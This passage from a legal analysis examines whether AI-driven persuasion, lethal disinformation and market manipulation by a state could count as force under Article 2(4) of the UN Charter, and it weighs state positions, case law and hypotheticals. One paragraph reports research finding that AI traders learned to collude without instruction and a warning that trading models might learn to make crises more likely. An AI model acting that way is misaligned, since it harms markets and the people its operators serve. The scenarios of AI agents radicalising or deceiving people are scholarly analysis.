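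| France (2019) | Does not rule it out, and would weigh the operation's origin, intrusion, effects and target |
| Ireland (2023) | Accepts that significant impairment of critical infrastructure may be enough |
| Norway (2021) | Accepts that severe disruption to the functioning of the state may be enough |

The American position is less strict than its examples suggest. The 2021 statement also lists context, intent and the identity of the actor as factors, and it describes what governments would "likely" view as force without excluding everything else. Italy hesitates because societies now depend on computers, so an attacker can stop an essential service without damaging anything. Ireland finds the same point persuasive but, unlike Italy, reaches a conclusion.

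Even the more open positions are about systems that stop working. Norway's examples are digital sabotage of power grids, telecommunications and banks. France mentions the penetration of military systems to weaken its defences. No government in the table gives an example of force in which an operation only changed people's minds. The Dutch government quoted its advisers' view that purely political pressure is not force, and departed from the traditional reading only for very serious financial or economic harm. Denmark's reference to "political coercion" comes closest to covering persuasion, but its only example is a cyber operation that causes a financial system to malfunction.

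Australia lists manipulating another country's electoral system to alter the result as a violation of the principle of non-intervention. The example appears in its contribution to the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), in a passage about harmful conduct that may not amount to force.

Many more governments have adopted the effects-based approach in statements published since 2024, but those statements have not settled whether non-physical harm can count as force. The largest group did so through the African Union's common position of January 2024, which covers 55 member states. Schmitt and Pakkam report that the position treats a cyber operation as force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional act of violence. Under the position, scale concerns matters such as duration, the nature and location of the targets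 and the types of weapon, while effects concern the extent of the damage. An operation that causes no damage is therefore unlikely to qualify.

Within NATO, Belgium published a position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, Kasper and Veersalu's survey of allied views at the start of 2026 found that many allies would consider severe non-physical consequences, including economic harm. Views have therefore shifted since 2019 towards considering loss of function and economic damage. This shift would support the market case much more than the persuasion case.

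### Hostile content as a security threat

Russia, China and their partners have long treated hostile content as a danger in itself, while Western governments mostly discuss attacks on computers. The heads of state of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (2006), a regional body that China, Russia and four Central Asian countries founded in 2001, warned that the misuse of information technology could bring catastrophes comparable to those caused by weapons of mass destruction.

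In 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization concluded the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*. An annex, the *List of Basic Terms in the Field of International Information Security*, defines "information war" as a confrontation between states in the information space. Its listed aims include damaging information systems, undermining political, economic and social systems, and "psychologically manipulating masses of the population to destabilize society and the State". A second annex, the *List of Basic Types, Sources, and Features of Threats*, lists information weapons and information warfare first and describes them as the main threat in the field. In 2011 four members promoted their ideas more widely by proposing an international code of conduct, according to Digital Watch's *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation*.

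The persuasion case fits much of this definition because State A's agents psychologically manipulated large numbers of people in State B. Lawyers could argue over whether State A meant to "destabilize" anything, because a referendum can change a country's course without causing disorder.

These governments would not necessarily call the operation a use of force. The agreement defines "information war" for the purpose of cooperation on information security, not to interpret Article 2(4). Schmitt and Pakkam report that the armed forces of Iran, which later joined the organisation, declared in 2020 that a cyber operation is force when it causes, or will probably cause, widespread and grave material damage to people or property. That position is near the American end of the table. One Iranian declaration is weak evidence of what Russia and China think, but it shows that a government can fear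 foreign content and still reserve the term "force" for physical harm.

The breadth of the 2009 definition also gives other governments a reason not to adopt it. A foreign broadcaster that reports on corruption may well undermine a political system, and a government that counted such reporting as a form of war would have an excuse for censorship at home.

### The persuasion case, factor by factor

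State B's strongest argument concerns severity, the factor with the greatest weight. The operation caused no deaths or physical damage, so it does not automatically count as force. But the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* also gives weight to harm to critical national interests, and to the scope, duration and intensity of the consequences. The result of a national referendum is plainly such an interest, and it may bind the country for decades.

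The comparison required by Rule 69 removes much of this advantage. State B needs a conventional operation that has similar effects and counts as force. It might suggest soldiers who occupy the polling stations and dictate the result, but the use of soldiers would make that force even if they failed to change a single vote. A closer counterpart is a foreign intelligence service that sends out undercover canvassers or secretly runs a popular newspaper. International law does not treat such propaganda as force. AI has let State A do the same thing on a new scale, with three million people, but a larger scale does not produce the kind of effect that force requires.

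Immediacy is also doubtful. The conversations went on for some time, and their effect appeared only when officials counted the votes. The experts thought states would be less likely to treat effects that build slowly as force. They gave weight to sudden harm because it leaves a state no time to settle the dispute peacefully, and State B can reasonably reply that a secret operation does the same.

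The lack of directness counts heavily against State B, because millions of people each made a decision between the agents' messages and the result. The experts regarded economic sanctions as indirect because market forces come between the measure and the damage. A voter's own judgement separates the messages from the result at least as much.

Measurability also weighs against calling the operation a use of force. The experts had in mind quantities such as the percentage of servers disabled. State B might be able to count the conversations that precisely, but not the votes they changed.

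The agents broke into no protected system and used channels open to anyone, which suggests low invasiveness. The one point in State B's favour is that State A targeted a single electorate, since the experts considered an operation more invasive when its intended effects are confined to one state.

The operation has no military character on these facts. If State A's military intelligence service had run the agents, some governments would consider that relevant, even though the voters would have received the same messages. France, for example, considers whether the instigator is military.

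State involvement is complete, because State A carried out the operation itself. This is the only factor that fully supports State B's case. It carries little weight alone, since a press release from State A's embassy would also have complete state involvement.

The presumptive legality factor favours State A, because the presumption covers propaganda and psychological operations. Agents who pretend to be citizens may break some other rule, but this factor concerns whether states have generally characterised this category of conduct as force, and they have not.

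There is no formula for weighing these factors, but they fairly clearly count against State B. It can show a grave political injury and a responsible state, but almost nothing that resembles a military act, so few governments are likely to describe the operation as force. Its chances would improve if the agents had also disabled the electoral register, because French, Norwegian and Irish lawyers would then have a loss of function to assess.

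### The argument from political independence

There is a better argument against this result than the eight factors provide. Article 2(4) protects "political independence" as well as territory, and a foreign state that secretly decides a referendum damages that independence more than one that briefly sends a patrol across the border. "Force" is a general term in a treaty without an end date, so its meaning can develop, and governments have already begun to accept that an operation can be force without causing physical damage. On this view, it is arbitrary to count disabling a power grid as force but not an operation that takes away a state's control over its own future.

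The opening premise has weak support in the text of Article 2(4), which prohibits force *against* political independence but does not make every attack on political independence a use of force. Before the 1970 Declaration, states considered almost exactly this argument when they discussed whether "force" included all forms of pressure, political ones among them, that had the effect of threatening a state's territorial integrity or political independence. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* records that the answer was no.

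The claim about the size of the injury is stronger. A changed constitution can matter more than a violated border, and that view is consistent with the law of force. But the Nicaragua judgment shows that conduct does not become force because the political threat is grave. Funding an armed rebellion also endangers a government's independence, and the International Court of Justice classed it as intervention rather than force. The court said the rule against intervention protects a state's choice of its political, economic, social and cultural system. If any sufficiently serious interference with that choice were force, the rule would lose much of its separate purpose.

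The premise that the meaning of "force" can evolve rests on a 2009 judgment in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on the San Juan river. The International Court of Justice held that "commerce" in an 1858 treaty now included carrying tourists. It reasoned, as quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit, that when parties to a treaty of very long or continuing duration use generic terms, knowing that their meaning is likely to change, they are presumed to have intended those terms "to have an evolving meaning". The UN Charter is certainly a treaty of that kind, and "force" is arguably such a term.

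The presumption allows a word's meaning to change but does not determine how. "Commerce" had come to include services in ordinary speech and business practice long before the case reached court, but no comparable change has brought persuasion within the meaning of "force". The drafting history is a further obstacle, because negotiators who twice considered and rejected a wider meaning are unlikely to have expected the word to acquire it later. That history is not conclusive, since they were rejecting familiar forms of pressure and were not asked about software that can hold three million conversations at once.

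Among the recent positions on non-physical force, Ireland's offers the most useful reasoning for State B. The Irish government argues that states must interpret the Charter in light of its object and purpose, and that force can therefore exist even when neither the means nor the impact is physical. Finland also relies on the Charter's object and purpose but is more cautious. It describes that purpose as preventing the escalation of armed activities, which is a reason to keep the thresholds high. Ireland's example is also infrastructure that no longer functions properly, whereas State B's referendum did function, since people voted and officials counted the votes accurately. Saying that foreign influence on voters "disabled" the vote uses the word metaphorically, and most governments would hesitate to accuse another state of unlawful force on that basis.

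The argument therefore fails as a statement of the law in late 2026, but that could change. Schmitt and Pakkam note that until governments reach a consensus, each has some freedom to interpret the rules in good faith. State B could announce that it regards the operation as force, and if enough governments agreed, the meaning of the word would begin to shift. There is little sign of that happening. The Cyber Law Toolkit found that, as of 2022, no victim state had called even a non-destructive cyber operation against critical infrastructure a use of force. A state whose only injury was that its voters were persuaded to oppose its position is unlikely to be the first to make such a claim.

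## Persuasion that ends in physical harm

State B's claim over its referendum is weak largely because the operation hurt nobody. Suppose instead that State A's agents had used the same private conversations to recommend a home remedy during an epidemic, and that the remedy fatally poisoned several thousand people. State B would then have suffered the kind of injury that governments readily accept as a mark of force, and the dispute would be about the cause of the harm rather than its type.

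### The argument that a lethal lie is force

State B's lawyers could argue that an operation's effects decide whether it is force, regardless of the means used. On this view, the messages caused deaths, and a state that kills people abroad by deceiving them has used force against their country.

Governments that have addressed the question judge force by its effects, but it is less clear whether those effects must occur. Israel's position, which the Cyber Law Toolkit reproduces, is that expected harm is enough. Judge Robinson of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) wrote in 2015 that a state can breach the prohibition on the use of force without firing a shot or killing anyone. *The International Law Protections against Cyber Operations Targeting the Healthcare Sector* (2023), a study by Oxford's Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC), assumes that the harm must occur and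 treats a failed operation as an attempt or perhaps a threat. If nobody had tried the remedy, State B would have a better claim under Israel's test than under ELAC's.

The premise about means is sound within its limits, but State A can still argue that the law on force has never covered propaganda. That argument is weaker here than in the referendum case. States tolerate one another's leaflets and broadcasts as attempts to change opinions, and that tolerance is a poor precedent for persuading foreigners to poison themselves.

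The weakest premise is that the messages caused the deaths. ELAC describes reports that people in different parts of the world died or became critically ill after drinking alcohol or bleach early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when private users and public figures were promoting unsafe home cures online. It concludes only that false information "led to or at least contributed to" such behaviour, and each person still had to decide to drink.

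### What it takes to cause a death in law

Lawyers divide causation into a factual question and a legal one. The usual factual test is whether the death would have happened without the message. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If a man received the same fatal advice from State A's agent and from his cousin, and would have followed either, then under this test neither of them caused his death. The legal question is how far along a chain of events responsibility should extend, and the answer depends partly on policy. Article 2(4) contains no causal test, and none is needed for a missile strike because the cause of the harm is obvious.

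The strictest candidate test for causation comes from the ICJ's 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, which required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" before Serbia would owe compensation for failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. ELAC cites a commentator who finds that courts applying this wording in effect require the harm to follow in one causal step. ELAC objects that the test would exclude starvation under a military blockade. The test would also exclude nearly every lie that leads to a death, because the listener's own act comes between the lie and the death.

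The United States would "likely" treat cyber activities as force if they "proximately result in death, injury, or significant destruction", according to a statement that Schmitt and Pakkam quote. If "proximately" means close in space and time, officials have to decide how close is close enough, a judgement ELAC criticises as arbitrary. But American courts often decide proximate cause by asking what was foreseeable, so an American lawyer could read the word much more widely. The reading matters a great deal because the same sentence also covers armed attack, which would open the way to a military reply.

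Directness is only one of eight factors the Tallinn Manual lists for judging whether a cyber operation is a use of force. A deceived person's decision makes the harm less direct, which weakens State B's claim but doesn't defeat it, and severe harm can outweigh the lack of directness.

Australia's wording is the widest, covering the "intended or reasonably expected direct and indirect consequences" of an operation. Indirect harm counts, and so does harm that was intended but not reasonably expected. State A therefore could not excuse its operation by showing that its plan had been unlikely to work. New Zealand takes a similar view, and ELAC found in 2023 that no other government had addressed the point in the cyber context.

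ELAC itself prefers a test of reasonable foreseeability, judged objectively. State A need not have foreseen a particular victim, only that death, injury or destruction would result. ELAC also would not require State B to prove a causal chain, provided that harm of this kind occurred and was foreseeable. That would solve the problem of the cousin, but it also seems to let State B count people who never saw State A's message.

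### The pandemic debate

The best-known claim that misinformation can be force appears in Milanovic and Schmitt's *Cyber Attacks and Cyber (Mis)information Operations* (2020), an article about the COVID-19 pandemic. They first discuss hacking, and think an operation that leads directly to multiple deaths, or to a significant rise in infections, would probably be force. They grant some merit to the objection that the virus killed the victims and the hackers merely hindered the state's response, but answer it with an analogy from criminal law. Someone who kicks a lifebelt out of a drowning man's reach so that he will die has murdered him, even though somebody or something else put him in the water. They think large-scale harm or evident malice could overcome doubts about causation.

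Milanovic and Schmitt discuss misinformation briefly and more cautiously. They write that credible falsehoods that persuade people to take dangerous substances as a precaution would violate the sovereignty of the state where those people fell ill. Such an operation "could" also be force, depending on how many people it harmed and how directly. In discussing human rights law, they argue that it makes no difference whether a state stops virus testing by disabling the laboratory or by destroying public confidence in the tests, since what matters is how much the operation contributed to the harm. That argument supports the same conclusion about force.

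ELAC, in a chapter written mainly by Priya Urs, also relies on foreseeability but reaches the opposite conclusion. It accepts that ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until someone pays, can be force when it disables a hospital's emergency services. In 2020 a woman in Düsseldorf with an aortic aneurysm died after such an operation forced her ambulance to go elsewhere. ELAC considers health disinformation unlikely to qualify because recipients choose whether to act on it. It quotes the legal scholar Henning Lahmann, who writes that it will "rarely be possible to rule out that the recipient might have retained agency". ELAC adds that merely raising the risk of death is not enough, and that a wider reading would make Article 2(4) ineffective.

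ELAC applies the same reasoning to CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a hypothetical in which an attack on a hospital's computers stops people from finding out where to get a virus test or what their result was. According to the scenario's analysis, as ELAC quotes it, the attack could count as force if people fell ill or died on a significant scale. ELAC doubts this, since some of those people might have caught the virus by ignoring distancing rules or refusing vaccination.

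ELAC's position rests on two doubts. The first is about evidence, because the message may have played only a small part in the decision. That is a serious problem when people refuse a vaccine, for which they may have a dozen reasons, but a much smaller one when a man drinks the exact mixture that an agent recommended to him an hour earlier. The second is about responsibility, on the view that even a successful lie leaves the final choice to the listener. This is less convincing, because State A sent the advice so that people would follow it, and it is odd to treat their doing so as an outside event that relieves State A of responsibility. Lahmann also offers ELAC weak support, since by ELAC's own account Lahmann favours presuming causation in disinformation cases, though not specifically under Article 2(4).

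ELAC's worry that the rule would be too broad is harder to answer. During the pandemic, the US military ran a disinformation campaign in the Philippines against China's Sinovac vaccine. The aim was to damage China's reputation, and the planners did not consider the effect on Filipinos' health. Any resulting deaths would not make the campaign a use of force under a test of intention, but they might under Australia's phrase "reasonably expected", if anyone could identify them. Governments that run such campaigns have an obvious reason to avoid a rule that would classify the campaigns as force. A narrower rule, limited to states that knew their advice was lethal, would exclude most careless propaganda.

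### When a choice breaks the chain

National law has dealt with this problem for longer than international law. The British legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later human act normally breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a drug dealer who handed over a filled syringe had not caused the death of the adult who injected himself, because the man knew what he was doing. The result should differ if the dealer had secretly filled the syringe with poison, because the man would not have chosen to take poison even though he injected himself. These principles do not bind the ICJ, but they are a useful guide where international law has no settled rule.

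Lawyers already accept that some cyber operations can count as force even when the harm comes through a human decision. Suppose hackers falsify an air traffic controller's screen and the controller, trusting it, directs two aircraft into each other. Hardly anyone would deny that this was force. Unlike the bleach drinker, the controller has little reason to doubt the information and no time to check it. A better test therefore seems to be whether the people who acted knew what harm would follow, and whether they had a fair chance to find out.

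### Five cases

State A sends a message, apparently from the police, to every phone in a packed stadium, warning that a bomb will explode in two minutes. Forty people die in the stampede. The crowd had no time to check the warning, and many of the dead made no relevant choice, since other people pushed them over. State B can also convincingly compare the message to a conventional act, such as an agent throwing a smoke bomb into the stands. State A might blame locked exits or argue that panic is not inevitable. In January 2018 a mistaken official alert told people in Hawaii that a missile was coming, and no fatal stampede followed. But a crush is easy to foresee in a full stadium, so most lawyers would probably find causation. They would be more likely to disagree about whether the harm was grave enough, because some scholars exclude minor incidents from Article 2(4). Milanovic and Schmitt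 reject a minimum threshold, and note that Britain's prime minister described the attempted murder of two people with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018 as a use of force.

**False medical advice** gives its victims longer to think. They could have asked a doctor, but they did not know the remedy was poisonous, so their choice was uninformed. If State A had put the same poison into medicine bottles, few would hesitate to call it force, although those victims would also have chosen to swallow it. If thousands of people were poisoned by one unusual recipe days after the agents recommended it, that would be good evidence that the advice caused harm across the group, even if nobody could say what had persuaded each person. Lawyers would disagree here much as ELAC disagrees with Milanovic and Schmitt. State B's claim is strong if the agents named the substance and the dose and State A knew the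 danger, and weak if they only spread distrust of doctors. The sovereignty claim is easier to make, since EU Cyber Direct's *COVID-19 and International Cyber Law* finds a violation when intentional misinformation foreseeably leads people to avoid treatment or medicate themselves dangerously.

In the third case, State A uses a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. A **false commander** appears on a military video link and orders State B's soldiers to fire on a crowd, which he describes as an armed unit about to attack. The soldiers know they are killing people, but they believe the order and the threat are real, and they have a duty to obey and only seconds to decide. State A has used State B's rifles much as a hacker might use its missile batteries. State B's claim that State A used force may be stronger here than in the other four cases. It would be weaker if the crowd were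 plainly unarmed, because soldiers must refuse an order to shoot unarmed people, and some lawyers would treat their obedience as a crime that breaks the causal link between State A and the deaths.

In the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, the law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues that the threat from deepfakes is so diffuse that their link to coercive effects is tenuous, and that spreading them in wartime is unlikely to count as an "attack" under the law of armed conflict. That reasoning fits videos that circulate among the public better than an order to a single platoon. Nasu also notes that deepfakes can be lawful ruses in war, so the question of force matters most when the two states are at peace.

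**AI agents that direct rioters** raise a different problem, because rioters know what they are doing. An agent finds angry young men in an online group, wins their trust over several weeks, and then tells them which police station to burn and when. On Hart and Honoré's test, their informed decision breaks the chain between the agent and the people who die in the fire. State B can avoid that test in two ways:

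- It can rely on the Nicaragua judgment, which treated arming and training rebels as force in itself. An agent that assigns targets is organising violence, and one that teaches recruits to make petrol bombs comes close to training them. Opponents would reply that the ICJ was dealing with real weapons and an organised armed movement.
- It can argue that the rioters acted on State A's instructions or under its direction or control. The arson would then legally be State A's own act, with no outsider to break the chain. Whether State A must also answer for things that the agent did unasked is a matter for the rules on attribution.

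Neither argument would work if the agent had only told people to be angry. Lawyers would therefore search the transcripts for times, places and targets.

In the last case, **slow radicalisation**, an agent befriends a lonely man and spends eight months telling him invented stories about crimes by a religious minority. It never suggests violence, but he eventually kills nine people. Few lawyers would call this a use of force. The man knew what he was doing and had months to reflect, and his family, his health and everything else he read are competing explanations for the killings. But a test based on foreseeability alone would not exclude the case, because a state that runs a hundred thousand such conversations might well expect a few to end in murder, and ELAC's test does not require it to know which. This is a good reason to combine foreseeability with some requirement of directness, as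 ELAC suggests.

Linking words to killings is also difficult in criminal law. *International Criminal Liability for Spreading Disinformation in the Context of Mass Atrocity* (2022) describes falsehoods as a breeding ground for incitement even when they contain no direct call to violence, and considers how far liability can extend. Direct calls are easier to punish because inciting genocide is a crime whether or not anyone acts on the words. The UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted a founder of the radio station RTLM of that crime. State B, however, must show that the influence operation caused the deaths, because its claim under Article 2(4) depends on them.

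### Personalised persuasion and free choice

In the experiments on political opinion, tailoring messages to each person added almost nothing to the models' persuasive effect. A lawyer for State B might argue that AI persuasion is so well adapted to each person that the victims did not choose freely, but this finding gives the argument little support. People apparently responded to reasons in the ordinary way, although some of the reasons were false. False reasons made their choices uninformed, as false claims in a printed leaflet could also do.

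Personalisation matters more when State A uses it to select victims. An agent that talks to millions of people can look for children, people with psychosis and people close to suicide, and concentrate on them. Legal systems often treat such people's choices as less than fully free, so the objection that the victim chose freely is much weaker. An agent can also stay in the conversation while the remedy takes effect, answer each doubt and advise against calling an ambulance. This takes away the victim's chance to discover the truth, which is close to kicking away a drowning person's lifebelt.

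AI has a clearer effect on foreseeability. ELAC points out that what a state can foresee depends on existing knowledge of how such operations work, and an AI campaign can generate that knowledge as it runs. Suppose State A tested its advice and found that one person in a thousand followed it. It should then expect about 3,000 poisonings among three million people, and could hardly claim that they were unforeseeable. Without those test records, State B would find it harder to prove that the poisonings were foreseeable, because the published experiments measured opinions and small donations, and no researcher could ethically test whether a chatbot can persuade people to drink poison.

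Better prediction would help State B most under the Australian wording, which already counts indirect harm that a state could reasonably expect. It would not satisfy ELAC, which holds that the listener's choice limits responsibility even when that choice is foreseeable.

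## Market disruption and economic harm

State B can prove more in the market case than in the persuasion case, because prices and withdrawals leave records and the losses appear within hours. But the harm is economic, which makes it difficult to show that the operation was a use of force. Governments have argued about economic harm since they wrote the UN Charter, and for most of that time they have declined to call it force.

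### The defeated Brazilian amendment

At the 1945 San Francisco conference, Brazil proposed that UN members refrain from force and also from "the threat or use of economic measures" that conflicted with the organisation's purposes. Brosche (1974), in *The Arab Oil Embargo and United States Pressure against Chile*, reports that delegates rejected the amendment by 26 votes to 2.

Most lawyers take the vote to mean that "force" was armed force. Brosche is less certain, because an American delegate had described the ban as absolute and all-inclusive, with no loopholes. That remark is weak evidence for a broader ban, because the delegate was explaining the words "or in any other manner". Those words prevent a state from defending an invasion by claiming a harmless purpose, but they don't extend the ban to boycotts.

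The question came up again in 1964, when a UN committee started work on a declaration of the Charter's basic principles. Britain's draft defined force as armed force, but Ghana, India and Yugoslavia wanted the word to include other pressure that threatened a state's territorial integrity or political independence. The UN report on that session summarises the debate, including several arguments directly relevant to market disruption.

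Supporters of a wide definition of force pointed out that the UN Charter uses "armed force" in some places and plain "force" in others, so the plain word should cover more. Opponents relied on Article 41, which lets the Security Council order a complete interruption of economic relations and classes this among measures "not involving the use of armed force". They argued that if a total embargo is not armed force, a lesser one can hardly breach Article 2(4). Supporters could answer that Article 41 excludes only *armed* force and leaves room for an economic kind. But that reading would bar states from cutting off trade without the Security Council's permission, except in self-defence, and states regularly did this. This was probably the best argument in the debate, because it rested on state practice.

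Self-defence caused a further problem, because Article 51 requires an armed attack. If an embargo counted as force, either its victim would have no right to defend itself, or Article 51 would have to allow a country to respond militarily when another refused to sell it grain. Some supporters of the wide definition accepted the first result and said that the victim could take unarmed measures. Delegates also doubted that anyone could draw a workable line, for example when a government limits its citizens' foreign spending and thereby ruins a neighbour that depends on tourism.

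The supporters still had a serious case, because many newly independent states depended on a single crop or mineral, and a rich customer could do them as much damage as an army. Some representatives also said that Brazil's amendment might have done better if all the UN's newer members had been in San Francisco.

The view that economic pressure can count as force was not adopted, but accounts differ on whether governments rejected it. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* states that they answered the question "in the negative". Brosche, writing much closer to the events, reports that the committee never reached a conclusion. Its members agreed in unofficial consultations to leave economic pressure out of the principle on force and deal with it under non-intervention. A British delegate stressed that such pressure could still be illegal intervention. The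 UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970) dates the resulting Friendly Relations Declaration to 24 October 1970.

Much the same thing happened at a conference on the law of treaties in Vienna. The conference adopted a rule that a treaty is void if a state obtained it by force in violation of the Charter's principles. Nineteen states proposed extending the rule to economic and political pressure, and Brosche thinks a clear majority would have voted for this. Western governments warned that the whole convention would lose support, so the sponsors settled for a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic pressure, which passed by 102 votes to none. Most governments were evidently willing to condemn economic pressure, but they could not agree to call it force.

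### Embargoes and blockades

The 1973 oil embargo raised the question of whether Article 2(4)'s ban on force covers economic pressure. During the war between Israel and its neighbours that October, ten Arab states agreed to cut oil production by at least 5% a month until Israel left the territories it had occupied in 1967. Several of them stopped all shipments to the United States, and later to the Netherlands. The Gulf states separately raised the posted price of crude by 70%. Brosche concluded that it was perhaps too early to say that Article 2(4) definitely prohibited the embargo. He also noted that the countries imposing it had been among the most vocal supporters of a ban on economic pressure.

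Sanctions and embargoes have remained outside the prohibition on the use of force, however much hardship they cause. A state that stops trading withholds goods or money it was free to withhold, unless a treaty says otherwise. A blockade can cause the same shortage, but it does so by using a navy to turn ships away, and the UN's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of ports by armed forces.

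Lawyers developed the effects-based approach to compare computer operations with bombs, and it works well when the effects resemble those of a bomb. But an embargo, which is not force, and a blockade, which is, can both empty a fuel depot. State B therefore cannot show which of the two the operation resembles just by proving that its economy suffered badly.

### What governments have left open

Several governments have since reconsidered economic harm, though only for cyber operations. Their statements appear in full in the Cyber Law Toolkit.

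The Dutch government began its 2019 statement with the traditional view, quoting its legal advisers, who wrote that suspending trade or freezing assets can badly hurt a state but had not so far counted as force. It then said that, for the moment, it could not rule out that a cyber operation causing very serious financial or economic damage might count as force, but it gave no example or figure. A Dutch legal adviser could cite this passage in support of State B, although it does not commit the government to a position.

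Norway was more specific in 2021. It said that scale and effects may be "physical or otherwise", and that using crypto viruses or other digital sabotage against a state's financial and banking system may be a use of force. It said the same of "other operations that cause widespread economic effects and destabilisation". Read alone, that phrase covers influence operations that disrupt markets. But it comes at the end of a passage about sabotaged power grids, telecommunications and banks, so a cautious lawyer would read it as covering similar operations.

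Finland's 2020 statement concerns armed attack, not the lower threshold of use of force, although people often cite Finland as a third supporter. The Finnish government noted that some had asked whether the collapse of a financial system should count as an armed attack, and replied that the question "merits further consideration". The government also called it "obvious" that a cyberattack must have caused death, injury or substantial material damage before a state may respond in self-defence. A purely financial collapse would not meet that test as Finland now states it.

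Denmark's example of a malfunctioning financial system supports the same conclusion as Norway's. Australia includes damage to a state's "functioning" among the effects that may matter. Brazil proposed the broadest rule of all in 1945, but in 2021 it called digital attacks with no direct physical effects a grey area and warned against hasty analogies between computer operations and conventional ones.

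### The experts and the stock exchange

The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether a cyber operation that targets the New York Stock Exchange and makes share prices collapse would be an armed attack. Some would not call it one because they were not satisfied that "mere financial loss" was the right kind of damage. Others thought the catastrophic effects were enough.

The passage comes from the commentary on self-defence, which was Rule 13 in 2013 and became Rule 71 in 2017. According to the introduction to *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Cambridge University Press), the second edition renumbered every rule and modified some of the commentary. Jensen, who belonged to both groups of experts, writes that the part on peace and security comes mostly from the first edition, and the disagreement over the crash carried over. Jensen also explains that the Manual records a majority where there was one. This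 passage refers only to "some" and "others", so neither side can claim that most of the experts agreed with it.

The experts disagreed about whether the crash was an armed attack, which is a higher threshold than use of force, and people who cite the example sometimes miss this distinction. Anyone who considers the crash an armed attack must also consider it a use of force, and someone who doesn't consider it an armed attack might still call it force. State B should therefore find more support for calling a crash a use of force than the split suggests. In their discussion of force, the experts also acknowledged that some people might apply the term to massive cyber operations that "cripple an economy", although economic coercion is presumptively lawful.

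But the crash in the experts' example followed an incident directed against the exchange. The experts separately say that non-destructive psychological operations intended solely to undermine confidence in an economy are not force, which describes the market case fairly well. State B's lawyers could argue that the operation was not intended "solely" to undermine confidence, since State A also wanted to empty a bank, but State A emptied the bank by undermining confidence in it.

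### Hacking, lying and trading

A hostile state can damage a market by tampering with the computers that run it, deceiving the people who trade there, or making manipulative trades itself. Prices may fall in the same way in each case, but the legal arguments differ.

The more open-minded governments mostly had **tampering** in mind, such as altering an exchange's records, locking a bank's ledger or overloading a trading system until it stops. In August 2020 attackers flooded the New Zealand stock exchange's website with traffic and interrupted trading on four consecutive days. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah, and then took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from the Iranian exchange Nobitex and made it inaccessible to anyone. The operations against Iran are closer to what Norway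 calls digital sabotage, but they are poor evidence of where the peacetime threshold lies, because Israel and Iran were already exchanging missiles.

**Deception** leaves the computers working normally. The exchange matches buyers with sellers and the bank pays its customers, but the traders and customers are acting on a lie. Neither the Norwegian examples nor the Danish one includes deception. The Dutch phrase might cover it if "cyber operation" includes posting false stories online, and the Tallinn experts used the term that broadly when they wrote about psychological operations.

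**Manipulative trading** has attracted even less attention from governments. In spoofing, a common technique, a trader places large orders to mislead others about demand, then cancels them before they are filled. American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing that contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. AI makes such conduct easier to automate, and AI traders may also manipulate markets without being instructed to. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that AI traders in simulated markets learned to collude without communicating. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

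Spoofing is a crime in many countries, but it has no obvious counterpart among conventional acts of force. The closest state practice is financial pressure. In 1956 the United States pushed Britain to withdraw from Suez partly by withholding financial support while investors were selling the pound, and governments did not treat that as force. A state's trading agents would come closer to the use-of-force threshold if they crashed an exchange's computers by flooding them with orders, but that would be tampering with the exchange's systems.

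### How quickly prices recover

False stories have moved large markets several times, usually for minutes.

| False story | Market reaction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013: the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account reports explosions at the White House | The Dow Jones index fell by about 1%, and the S&P 500 lost some $136 billion in value | About five minutes |
| May 2023: a fake image, apparently made with AI, shows an explosion near the Pentagon | The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% | Minutes, once officials denied it |
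| April 2025: a false headline reports that Donald Trump is considering a 90-day pause in tariffs | The S&P 500 went from a steep loss to a gain of more than 3%, adding roughly $2 trillion | The gain disappeared within about half an hour, after a White House denial |

The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, claimed the 2013 hack. The group broke into a news agency's account rather than a financial system, so the damage to the market came from deception. Jensen cites the incident as an example of malicious activity far below the threshold of armed conflict. The 2025 headline, which involved no hacking or deepfake, seems to have come from a misreported television interview. It moved far more money than the other two stories.

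Figures for market losses exaggerate the economic harm. When the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value and regained it five minutes later, no factories had closed. Investors who sold at the bottom lost about as much as their buyers gained. The episode mostly transferred wealth rather than destroying it, which is a good reason to doubt that such a loss resembles damage from a weapon.

These prices also recovered because the stories were easy to check. Reporters at the White House could see that nothing had exploded. A false report that a country's largest bank was insolvent would be harder to disprove, because nobody can inspect the bank's accounts in five minutes and people would expect its directors to deny the report even if it were true.

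### How a false story can break a sound bank

A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so it can be solvent and still unable to pay everyone at once. If too many people withdraw, it must sell its loans quickly and at a discount, and the losses can use up its capital.

Suppose a bank holds *C* in cash and has capital of *E*, meaning that its assets exceed its debts by that amount. In a hurry, it can sell its loans for only a fraction *f* of their value. If customers withdraw an amount *W* larger than *C*, the bank has to raise *W* − *C*. To do this it sells loans worth (*W* − *C*)/*f* and loses (*W* − *C*)(1 − *f*)/*f*. It becomes insolvent when that loss exceeds *E*, which happens when

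*W* > *C* + *Ef*/(1 − *f*).

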